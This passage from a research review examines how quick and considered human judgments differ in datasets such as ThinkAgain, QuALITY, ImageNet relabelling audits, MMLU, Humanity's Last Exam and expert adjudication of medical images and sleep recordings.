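The slow answers were also not very good. Their average squared error was 0.216 on the estimation questions and 0.242 on the political claims, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. These errors, combined with the published figures for how far slow answers were from 50 percent, imply that users gave the right answer an average probability of about 67 percent on estimation questions and 65 percent on political claims. If every user had put at least 60 percent on the right answer, the average error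 would have been at most 0.16, so many people must have been confident and wrong even at the end. The published figures don't show how many of them were wrong from the start.

The researchers did not test their expectation that quick and slow answers would be very similar on both very easy and very difficult questions. Users could stop early, so a "slow" answer to a very difficult question might have taken 30 seconds or less. If the two answers match on such a question, the user may have given up, and we can't tell whether more thought would have helped.

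The other main problem was that differences between people looked like noise. The researchers hoped to predict a person's slow answers from those of similar people, much as a film site recommends films that people with similar tastes enjoyed. This works only if people differ in stable ways, and half of the users answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked users by accuracy on a random half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds of users were equally accurate. One of the two most successful prediction methods did not use any information about who was answering or what the question was about.

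An earlier pilot found larger differences between quick and slow answers. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, describes 37,562 answers from paid online workers to 500 estimation questions and 500 political claims. The workers answered four times, after 5 to 320 seconds for estimates and 20 to 540 seconds for political claims. The average of the quickest answers pointed to the right verdict on 59 percent of estimation questions, and the average of the slowest on 79 percent. For political claims, the figures were 56 and 65 percent.

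The shorter first deadline probably explains part of the difference. Five seconds is barely enough to read an estimation question, and most people began by saying 50 percent. Actual reversals, where people crossed from one side of 50 percent to the other, were less common. They occurred between successive answers 13, 13 and 6 percent of the time on estimates, and 12, 11 and 5 percent of the time on political claims.

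More time also made people more confident. On political claims, it made them right slightly more often, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so the squared error of their probabilities tended to rise. By this measure, the slower probabilities would have been worse labels for a developer to use.

### Reading against the clock

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a computer program couldn't answer by finding a single sentence. They hired writers, many with experience of teaching or literature, to read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and write ten multiple-choice questions about each, with four options per question.

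Five timed readers then tried each question. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, but they saw the passage for only 40 seconds and then had five more seconds to answer. This gave them time to skim or search for a word, but not to read the passage. Another three or five readers had no time limit. They read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions that two writers had written about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 people who had passed a reading test, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain much of the gap between them.

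The reference answer was the majority choice among the untimed readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues called a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong. Of the 6,737 questions in the dataset, 3,360 (49.9 percent) were hard. The label covers both counterintuitive questions and ones where readers were guessing. It can also cover questions where they ran out of time, because a missing answer counted as wrong.

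The untimed readers had helped set the reference answers, so their own accuracy would have been a biased measure of how well careful readers do. Three people new to the passage therefore answered each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority answer was correct on 97.0 percent of the easy questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones.

| | Fresh untimed majority right | Fresh untimed majority wrong |
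|---|---|---|
| **Timed majority right** | 196 | 6 |
| **Timed majority wrong** | 147 | 18 |

At the panel level, careful reading corrected 147 errors, or 89 percent of the quick errors, and introduced 6. People given more time on misleading base-rate problems corrected only about 15 percent of their errors. The untimed readers had much more information, because they had read a text that contained the answer.

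### How much the hard questions prove

The timed and untimed panels in this table disagreed on most of the hard questions and almost none of the easy ones. This is not strong support for the clustering claim, because the argument is circular. A question counted as hard because the timed majority had missed the answer that most untimed readers chose, so quick and considered answers were bound to disagree on the hard questions.

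The fresh panel's accuracy was the only part of the result that could have come out differently. The panel failed to reproduce the reference answer on 11 percent of hard questions and 3 percent of easy ones, so careful readers can usually reproduce it even when the question is hard. Because there were so few errors, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percentage points.

The nearly even split between hard and easy questions is even weaker evidence. Timed readers were right 48.2 percent of the time. If each reader had that same chance of being right on every question, most of the five readers would have been wrong on 53 percent of the questions by luck alone. We would therefore expect a split close to half and half even if all the questions were equally difficult.

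The fresh panel's errors are a better reason to think that the questions really differ, and so are the results from language models, which did worse on the hard questions even though they were under no time pressure. The best system in the original paper got 55 percent of all questions right but only 46 percent of the hard ones. The system that led the *QuALITY* leaderboard in September 2024 got 83 percent of all questions and 77 percent of the hard ones. These scores are far out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but the gap suggests that the "hard" label reflects a real difference between the questions.

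Hard questions don't seem to differ from easy ones mainly in how much reading they need. Untimed readers thought that 26 percent of hard questions required at least a third of the passage, compared with 22 percent of easy ones.

A direct check would give the same questions to a second group of hurried readers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, which studied whether written arguments help people choose between two answers. In one condition, readers saw the passage for 90 seconds and chose between the right answer and a single wrong one without seeing any arguments.

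For some questions, the researchers had used a particular wrong option only because at least three of the five original timed readers had chosen it. The new readers were right 70 percent of the time on these questions, even though the questions looked counterintuitive and most of the new readers should have made the same mistake. They did worse, at about 63 percent, on questions where only the untimed readers had singled out the wrong option as tempting.

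Parrish and colleagues would have expected the opposite and had no compelling explanation. Guessing was easier with two options instead of four, but probably not by enough to explain the result. Someone who knows the answer 40 percent of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 70 percent of the time with two options and 55 percent with four. At most 40 percent of the original timed readers had got these questions right. The new readers also had twice as long, though doubling the time from 60 to 120 seconds in pilot rounds made little difference overall. Some of the original failures were therefore probably bad luck, and another small group may do better on the same questions.

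### Paid difficulty and missing disagreements

The proportion of hard questions in QuALITY also depended on how writers were paid. Pang and colleagues paid them $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers found clear and answered as the writer intended. Writers earned this bonus on 42% of questions. They also received feedback after each round, including which wrong option readers had found most tempting, and could lose the work if too few of their questions qualified.

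The timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, probably because they found better ways to search, so the same question might have counted as hard early in the project and easy later. The share of hard questions also varied by type of text, from about 55 percent for fiction, mostly science fiction, to 40 percent for articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26 percent for other non-fiction. The overall figure of 49.9 percent results from these choices, and we can infer little from it about how often quick readers fail on questions that nobody designed to defeat them.

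Contested questions are largely missing from the final set. The researchers discarded 883 of the original 7,620 questions because the untimed readers reached no majority or because most of them found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. If a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40 percent of the questions about a passage, the researchers replaced that reader's answers with new ones from someone else. They also discarded all of a reader's answers from any round in which that reader's accuracy fell below 75 percent.

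These rules are sensible for building a test with clear answers, and they may have removed mostly careless work. But they would also remove readers with a defensible but unusual interpretation of a story. Even among the remaining questions, individual readers rated 7.2 percent of hard ones as ambiguous or unanswerable, compared with 4.9 percent of easy ones.

ThinkAgain might have filled this gap, because Evans and colleagues also had researchers judge how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, a question on which careful people can easily differ. But volunteers provided too little data to use.

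### Why the two datasets differ

The most important difference is probably what people could do with the extra time. An untimed QuALITY reader could see all the relevant evidence. ThinkAgain users had to make their estimates from their own knowledge, and they had at most eight minutes to check a political claim that might take a careful researcher hours. In the pilot, even the most accurate fifth of users stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds.

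More time also seems to help less when people can't read the whole QuALITY passage. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave skilled readers five minutes per question, along with quotations from the passage that supported each of two options. The readers were right 75 percent of the time, wrong 17 percent, and declined to choose the rest of the time. Individual readers who had read the whole passage matched the reference answer 91 percent of the time, even though they had four options instead of two. The comparison is rough because the readers and questions were different.

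The answer format also matters, because a ThinkAgain user with no idea could say 50 percent each time, while a QuALITY reader who was guessing had to choose one of four options and would usually be wrong. ThinkAgain also recorded successive answers from the same person, who may have stuck to a first impression, while QuALITY compared separate readings of the passage.

In ThinkAgain's pilot, a computer program generated the estimation questions and the political claims came from PolitiFact's records, so no question was chosen because quick answers to it were wrong. In this respect ThinkAgain is a fairer sample of disagreement, but it has so few answers per question that it is hard to tell where quick and considered answers disagree. To get larger differences, Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that require more thought and research, and on which answers improve gradually with extra work.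 People are unlikely to keep working on a question if more effort seldom improves their answer.

### Newer timed datasets

*Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues, 2025) collected quick and considered judgments of 45 short arguments. Thirty people judged each argument twice. In the quick round, they read a premise, solved a riddle, and then judged a conclusion within a time limit, when the premise was no longer on the screen. Later they saw the premise and conclusion together and had two minutes to answer and write their reasons. They chose from six options, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true".

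The changes differed by type of argument. Some items, designed to mislead people who answered quickly, described a crime and a suspect who didn't fit it. On these, people tended to switch from judging the suspect probably guilty to judging the suspect probably innocent. When the suspect fit the crime, most kept their first answer. This pattern supports the clustering claim, and because the researchers sorted the items by design, they avoided QuALITY's circularity.

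But the quick round tested memory as well as thought. Someone who had forgotten a detail of the premise might change their answer just from seeing it again. On fallacies and logic problems, much of the change was between "more likely to be true" and "absolutely must be true", so people may have been using the scale differently more than changing their minds.

Vision research offers other ways to define difficulty without relying on people's quick errors. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes an experiment in which people identified objects after a brief glimpse and later saw the same images with no time limit. The researchers had sorted the images of rotated objects by whether an image-recognition program got them right. With unlimited time, people needed only two seconds on average and found the task very easy. They would therefore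 have corrected almost any quick error, which makes these images very different from a political claim.

*SATBench* (2022) controls for people's tendency to spend longer on harder items. Participants learned to name the object in an image when they heard a beep, which came at a different fixed time in each block of trials. Because the experimenters set the time, slow answers were not concentrated on the hard images.

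The largest of the newer datasets, from *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), contains 200,382 judgments of 4,771 photographs of household objects. Viewers saw each photograph for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then chose from 50 names with no time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each of six durations, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. The researchers measured a photograph's difficulty by how long most people needed to see it to name the object.

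Most of the photographs were easy, and quick errors were concentrated in a small group that needed much longer viewing. Twelve people who saw 200 of the photographs in a laboratory were nearly always right after 10 seconds, even on the hardest. As in QuALITY, part of this pattern follows from defining hard items as those people get wrong when they answer quickly. The "considered" judgments here involved only a longer look, with no research or discussion.

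The photographs came from two existing collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet, and nobody had chosen them to be hard for quick viewers. Mayo and colleagues warn of the opposite problem in building datasets, where developers who keep only the images on which several quick annotators agree are likely to throw out many of the hard ones. Quick labels could then look more reliable than they are, because the images most likely to be mislabeled would be missing.

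## Careful relabelling of machine-learning datasets

Many of the labels used to train and test AI systems began as quick judgments. Researchers have since judged items in several well-known datasets again, more carefully. These audits show where quick labels fail in datasets that developers use, but the pattern of errors they find depends a good deal on which items the auditors chose to check.

### How ImageNet got its labels

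Some of the photographs in Mayo and colleagues' experiment came from ImageNet. In its standard test, a model sorts 50,000 photographs into 1,000 classes, from breeds of dog to kitchen tools. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the dataset's builders took one class at a time, searching the internet for images of it and then asking online workers whether it appeared in each one. Projects like this usually put each question to several workers and keep the majority answer.

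A yes-or-no check is fast, but it is a leading question. Someone who sees a school bus with the proposed label "passenger car" may well accept it, even though they would have picked "school bus" from a list. Because every worker sees the same tempting label, the check can make an easy image counterintuitive. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a different task for 10 random images from each class, in which workers chose a label for each distinct object from a short list of candidates.

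Rechecking a whole dataset takes a lot of work, so auditors usually start by selecting items that may be mislabelled, often those where a trained model's prediction differs from the existing label. Reviewers then see each selected item with several possible labels and can accept more than one.

### A wider choice of labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected candidate labels from six image-recognition models. On a trial set of 256 images, these candidates included 97 percent of the labels that five computer vision experts had chosen. The researchers kept the original label where every model agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to online workers. Five workers did each task, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight candidate labels shown together. The researchers combined the answers with a method that, like GLAD, estimates how reliable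 each worker is. Here, a considered judgment is one made after comparing several labels, and it need not come from an expert or take a long time.

Relabelling left 3,163 images with no label. For 90 percent of the rest, the new labels included the original one. About 29 percent of the relabelled images showed several objects or belonged to a class with a near-duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". One photograph of a desk was labelled only "monitor", although it also showed a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp.

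These figures may make the errors look more concentrated than they were. The 10 percent comes to about 4,700 images, all among the 24,889 that workers reviewed, or 22 percent of the reviewed images that received a label. The other half of the dataset is counted as having no errors only because workers did not review it.

Animals that look alike were still hard to label. Workers who later examined the models' remaining mistakes often could not tell closely related classes apart, and Beyer and colleagues judged their new labels for such classes to be only about as good as the old ones.

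### Ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten datasets of images, text and sound. To find labels that were likely to be wrong, they had a model predict labels for items it had not trained on. From its predictions, they estimated how often labellers confuse each pair of classes, such as tigers and cheetahs, and so how many labels were wrong in total. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favoured a different label.

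Five online workers reviewed each suspected label error, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. They could choose the existing label, the model's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the existing label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose only that label.

| Dataset | Suspects checked | Share confirmed as errors (%) | Estimated errors in whole dataset (%) |
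|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 20 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2,235 | 26 | 5.85 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 2,360 | 19 | 1.54 |
| ImageNet (images) | 5,440 | 54 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75 | 10.12 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88 | 1.09 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55 | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 1,000 | 73 | 3.90 |
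| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90 | 1.35 |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51 percent of the items the model flagged as errors, and the estimated error rate averaged 3.3 percent. Some of the model's false alarms were odd views of ordinary things, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit.

Items counted as "confirmed" errors even when the workers reached no majority, so a confirmed error isn't always a wrong label. Among the film reviews, there was no majority on 552 of the 725 confirmed errors, and many of those reviews may simply have been mixed. Most workers preferred the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7 percent of the dataset. On ImageNet, the workers reached no majority on about a fifth of the confirmed errors, and for another fifth most of them thought both labels applied to the image.

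### Errors among the images nobody suspected

The 5.83 percent for ImageNet includes only errors that the model had flagged. To check for errors it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from each class. This came to 1,934 images because 66 classes had no flagged image. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers. At least two experts judged each image. They agreed on 77 percent and settled the rest together.

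The experts found errors in 41 percent of the images the model had flagged and 16 percent of the unflagged ones. But the unflagged images made up 89 percent of the dataset, so they contained roughly three-quarters of all the errors. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6 percent to about 20 percent, a figure that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) repeats in its summary of earlier audits.

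The 20 percent figure depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the errors in the unflagged images, both labels applied, so the original label was incomplete but not wrong. Excluding these cases, the share of wrong labels in ImageNet estimated from the experts' figures is about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent estimated from Beyer and colleagues' labels.

This review also compares quick and considered judgments of the same flagged images. By vote, the online workers marked 42 percent of the images as errors, almost the same share as the experts did. But the workers endorsed the model's suggestion more often (for 25 percent of images, compared with 18 percent for the experts), while the experts more often rejected both labels (11 percent, compared with 6 percent for the workers). The workers apparently still tended to accept a plausible label they were shown, which is probably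 how some of the original errors arose. The similar totals don't show how often the two groups marked the same images as errors.

### Checking every image

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided the sampling problem by relabelling all 50,000 images. They trained seven annotators and gave them related classes to work on in groups. The annotators studied each class before labelling it, consulted a website of expert-verified wildlife photographs, and could see model suggestions. The researchers rewrote class definitions as problems came up.

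The researchers found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Another 33.3 percent of images showed more than one class, compared with 11 to 22 percent in earlier audits. The difference partly reflects how hard people looked. At first, the annotators tried to label every object, including some only a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from context. The researchers then told them to label only what stands out on first viewing, because otherwise the labels depended on how persistent each person was.

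Because nobody selected the images, these figures allow a fairer test of where the errors occurred. The original labels were wrong for 8.8 percent of images with a single class and 8.3 percent of images with several. Crowded scenes account for many incomplete labels, but their labels were no more likely to be plainly wrong, presumably because any of several answers would have been right.

Difficulty mattered more. The published accuracies show that, among images with a single class, the original label was wrong on 21 percent of those that the language model GPT-5.4 got wrong and 5 percent of those it got right, judged by the new labels. This supports the clustering claim with a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the original labellers. But the gap is probably overstated, because any mistake in the new labels would make both the original label and the model look wrong.

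Some labelling errors take expertise to spot. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that a layperson could hardly tell from the viper. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the error by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on such fine distinctions.

Even trained annotators made many mistakes on difficult images. In a case study the team cites, the annotators looked again at a challenging set where the language model GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and about half the time they adopted its label or added it to their own. The new labels are therefore probably much better than the old ones, but they aren't final, and the team is still checking them.

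### Flawed questions in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, widely used to compare language models. Students collected the questions from free online sources, so its errors didn't come from crowd workers' quick votes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues took a random sample of 100 questions from each subject. Fourteen experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right and matched the answer key. They looked for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, for evidence from textbooks or official websites.

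Weighted by the size of each subject, the results imply that 6.49 percent of questions are flawed. The rates vary enormously.

| Subject | Flawed questions per 100 | Most common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong answer in the key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 25 | Wrong answer in the key (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | Several right answers (11) |
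| Human sexuality | 17 | Unclear question (11) |
| Business ethics | 14 | Unclear question (14) |
| Formal logic | 13 | Several right answers (9) |

These seven subjects account for half of the 338 flawed questions in the sample, while nine others had none. Virology has a higher rate of flawed questions than professional law, but professional law has more than nine times as many questions, so it probably contains about three times as many flawed ones.

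The questions were sampled at random, which makes the concentration of errors in certain subjects convincing, but the errors often had causes other than difficulty. Many of the wrong virology answers belong to fairly simple questions, such as what a pandemic is, and Gema and colleagues suspect that someone copied the answers incorrectly from a textbook. In college chemistry, software had split some long questions so that part of the question became option A. Subjects that require specialised knowledge didn't necessarily have more errors either. The experts found no flaws in medical genetics or college physics and only one in professional medicine.

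Other flawed questions are closer to being contested. Some law questions leave out which country's law applies, even though the answer depends on it. The experts also found reputable sources that gave conflicting answers to a question about how corrupt people thought Ethiopian political parties were in 2013. Across the whole test, wrong answers in the key make up only about a fifth of the estimated flaws, and unclear questions more than a third.

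### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, but reviewers had little time to check the answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this test to be difficult for the best language models. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these against a set of criteria, and a second round of review determined which to accept.

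The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Their approval was therefore a quick judgment, even though they were experts. The organisers later offered rewards for finding errors, removed the ones that were correctly reported, and finalised the test at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

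Many errors remained in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes while testing its agent on these questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit that FutureHouse then published in July 2025, which covered all 321 text-only questions in the two fields. The agent and independent experts compared the official answers with published research, which directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

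The filter probably helped to raise the share of questions with wrong answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 3.3 percent of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 18 percent of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, who had only a few minutes to check each one. The filter also keeps very difficult questions, and model scores alone can't separate these from questions with wrong answers.

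The organisers replied by revising their paper and having experts check a health-related subset. They estimated expert disagreement at 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough. The gap between 18 and about 30 percent may partly reflect different rules for deciding when an answer is wrong. The choice of rule matters most for questions open to interpretation. Both figures come from fields already suspected of having errors, and neither is an error rate for the whole exam, which also covers mathematics and the humanities.

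Later revisions changed the questions as well as the answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a review in which outside experts, with help from models, revised and certified 1,143 questions and left others in dispute. A revision can fix unclear wording or a wrong answer, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers. The organisers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they have cleaned up with outside feedback. In September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones.

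The 2026 revision, HLE-Diamond, cuts the exam to 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a guide from a firm that tests AI models, calls it "refined and updated" and says it has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Because the mix of questions also changed, the difference between a model's scores on the two versions doesn't measure how many wrong answers the revision removed.

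### Whether corrections change the ranking of models

If an error lowers every model's score by about the same amount, correcting it raises the scores but does not change the ranking. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised questions in *HLE-Verified*. If each model's gain was within that range, the gap between any two changed by at most 3 points, which could change the order only of models that had scored within 3 points of each other.

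Gema and colleagues report more dramatic changes on MMLU. In virology, one version of the model Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first once they excluded the flawed questions. But only 43 virology questions in their sample were sound, and the ten models they compared got between 37 and 40 of them right, so a single question could move a model several places. Some of the other scores look mistaken. In human sexuality, GPT-4 supposedly fell from 91 percent on all 131 questions to 43 percent on the 83 sound ones. Both scores can't be right, because the first means it missed about 12 questions in total and the second means it missed 47 of the sound ones.

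Models' rankings on ImageNet have stayed fairly stable after relabelling. Beyer and colleagues list scores for 30 models under the old and new labels, and only two neighbouring pairs swap places. Among the ten models Volkov and colleagues tested, the top two and bottom three kept their positions. The five in between, whose old scores were within about 2 points of each other, changed order.

The three general-purpose language models gained 5 to 6 points, but the models trained specifically on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. The ImageNet models probably gained less because they had already learned the original labellers' habits. For example, images labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30 percent of the time. Two of the strongest models in Beyer and colleagues' study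 matched it 71 percent of the time, so they must have learned which object the labelling process tended to favour.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect among 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test. But on just the images where reviewers had agreed on a different label, the first-place model dropped to 29th and the last-place model rose to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. However, the way they selected images for review may have exaggerated the reversal. An image entered this group only if reviewers accepted the label that ResNet-50, one of the 34 models, had predicted, which favours ResNet-50 and models like it. The model that rose to first place was ResNet-18, a smaller model of the same design, and ResNet-50 came second.

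## Expert panels and disputed labels

When people label an item differently, the dataset's builders usually still need a single answer. Experts settle on one through a process called adjudication. Their answer is a considered judgment in the sense that they have expertise, know the item is disputed and often see the earlier answers.

### Ways to settle a disputed label

Suppose two of three eye doctors see no disease in a photograph and the third sees a mild case. If they vote, the label is "no disease", however good the third doctor's reasons are. If a senior expert decides, that person may spot what the majority missed, but nobody catches their mistakes. If the three discuss the photograph until they agree, the third doctor may persuade the others by pointing to a damaged blood vessel, or may give in and let a wrong label stand.

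*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes the senior-expert method. Two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. A senior haematologist chose the reference answer when they disagreed or only one of them answered. When the two agreed, their answer became the reference without further review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes the same rule in an eye-screening programme in Thailand, where a grade was final if an algorithm and a human grader both gave it. This saves expert time, but errors that both make go uncorrected.

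Some studies also check labels that nobody disputed. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a cardiologist reviewed a random sample of the heart tracings that most of a five-person panel had called negative. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* covers 6,327 eye photographs, each graded by three ophthalmologists who had passed an entrance test. All three agreed on 58 percent, only two agreed on 37 percent, and all three differed on 4 percent. Senior experts received the disputed photographs and a tenth of the undisputed ones.

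### What a vote misses in eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed. The table compares their original majority vote with the final consensus on 1,813 usable photographs.

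| Consensus grade | Photographs | Majority vote gave another grade | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1,478 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Mild | 125 | 63 | 50 |
| Moderate | 144 | 26 | 18 |
| Severe | 50 | 14 | 28 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 16 | 1 | 6 |

The discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them. The changes seem to cluster heavily on mild disease partly because the table sorts photographs by the considered answer. In 80 of the 113 cases, the majority had seen no disease. Someone who had only the votes would have to sort by the majority's grade, and would see much weaker clustering. The discussion changed 5 percent of the photographs the majority had graded "no disease", 10 percent of those it had graded "mild" and 16 percent of those it had graded "moderate".

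Individual specialists found between 74 and 82 percent of the cases graded moderate or worse by consensus, and their majority vote found 88 percent. The specialists had helped set that standard, which inflated their scores. Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion each found 75 or 76 percent, and their majority vote found 84 percent.

A retina specialist examined 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus. The most common cause, at 36 percent, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can be the only sign of mild disease. These misses nearly always made the ophthalmologists' grade too low. Another 20 percent involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion, which usually made the grade too high. A further 16 percent were disputes over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, and in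 these the grade was too high about as often as too low.

The specialists found that the official definitions left some cases between grades unclear, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise boundaries. Some changes therefore reflected the new boundaries rather than a corrected oversight, and a different panel could reasonably have drawn those boundaries elsewhere. Because the study uses the consensus as the reference answer, it counts every change as a correction and can't detect errors that the discussion introduced.

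The choice of label also affected what Krause and colleagues could learn about their AI model. They measured how well it ranked photographs with at least mild disease above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sharper images raised the score by only about 0.01 when the majority vote was the answer key, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the key. A likely reason is that sharper images help the model find the tiny lesions that the majority overlooked.

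### First and final readings of chest X-rays

One way to test a panel's consensus is to see whether a second panel, working separately, reaches the same answers. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. The radiologists first read each image alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments about their disagreements for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

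The table shows how well the panels agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reports it.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority votes | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
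| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped most with fractures and edema. A fracture is easy to overlook but hard to deny once someone points it out, so one radiologist who saw it usually persuaded the other two. Recording a fracture whenever any radiologist reported one worked just as well as discussion. With edema, the radiologists mostly disagreed about how much haziness should count, and after discussion they usually decided that edema was absent.

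For pneumothorax, discussion settled disagreements within each panel but did not increase agreement between the two panels. The panels reached opposite unanimous conclusions on one case, so at least one of them must have been wrong. Agreement on nodules fell slightly, partly because one panel more often chose "hedge", which the analysis counted as present. Both the clustering of disagreements and the value of discussing them therefore depend on the type of finding.

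### Disagreements that discussion left open

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied which disagreements remain after discussion. They divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals. The technologists assigned every 30-second stretch to one of five stages, such as rapid eye movement (REM) sleep.

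The three members of a panel disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 stretches, or 44 percent. They then took turns reviewing the disputes. Each member could see the others' answers and reasons, and had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines for their own answer. After one turn each, they still disagreed on 1,667 stretches, or 37 percent of the original disagreements and 16 percent of the dataset.

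Initial and lasting disagreement were sometimes linked to different features of an item. When the brain-wave signal was complex overall, the odds of an initial disagreement were about 25 percent higher, but the odds that it would persist were about 43 percent lower. When the signal changed character within the 30 seconds, initial disagreement was no more likely, but the odds that it would persist were about 72 percent higher. This is probably because experts can make sense of a complicated signal by looking again carefully, but looking again doesn't settle which stage to assign to a stretch that contains parts of two.

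The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was whether the panel members cited different features, such as slow brain waves, in their reasons. Some of this link is to be expected, because people who choose different stages usually cite different rules. Comparisons between types of panel are less certain than they look, since the thousands of stretches came from only 12 panels.

An unresolved stretch may not be truly contested, because the first member to review it had no chance to answer the other two, and another round might have settled it. More information might also help. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), an analysis of doctors' evaluations of medical AI, found that missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. But missing context and unclear wording explained only about 3 percent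 of the variation.

Adjudication can matter for patients even when it leaves many disputes unresolved. Across the 12 recordings, it changed the share of sleep classified as REM by between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points, and lowered it on average. Doctors use this share when diagnosing and treating sleep disorders.

### Crowds compared with experts

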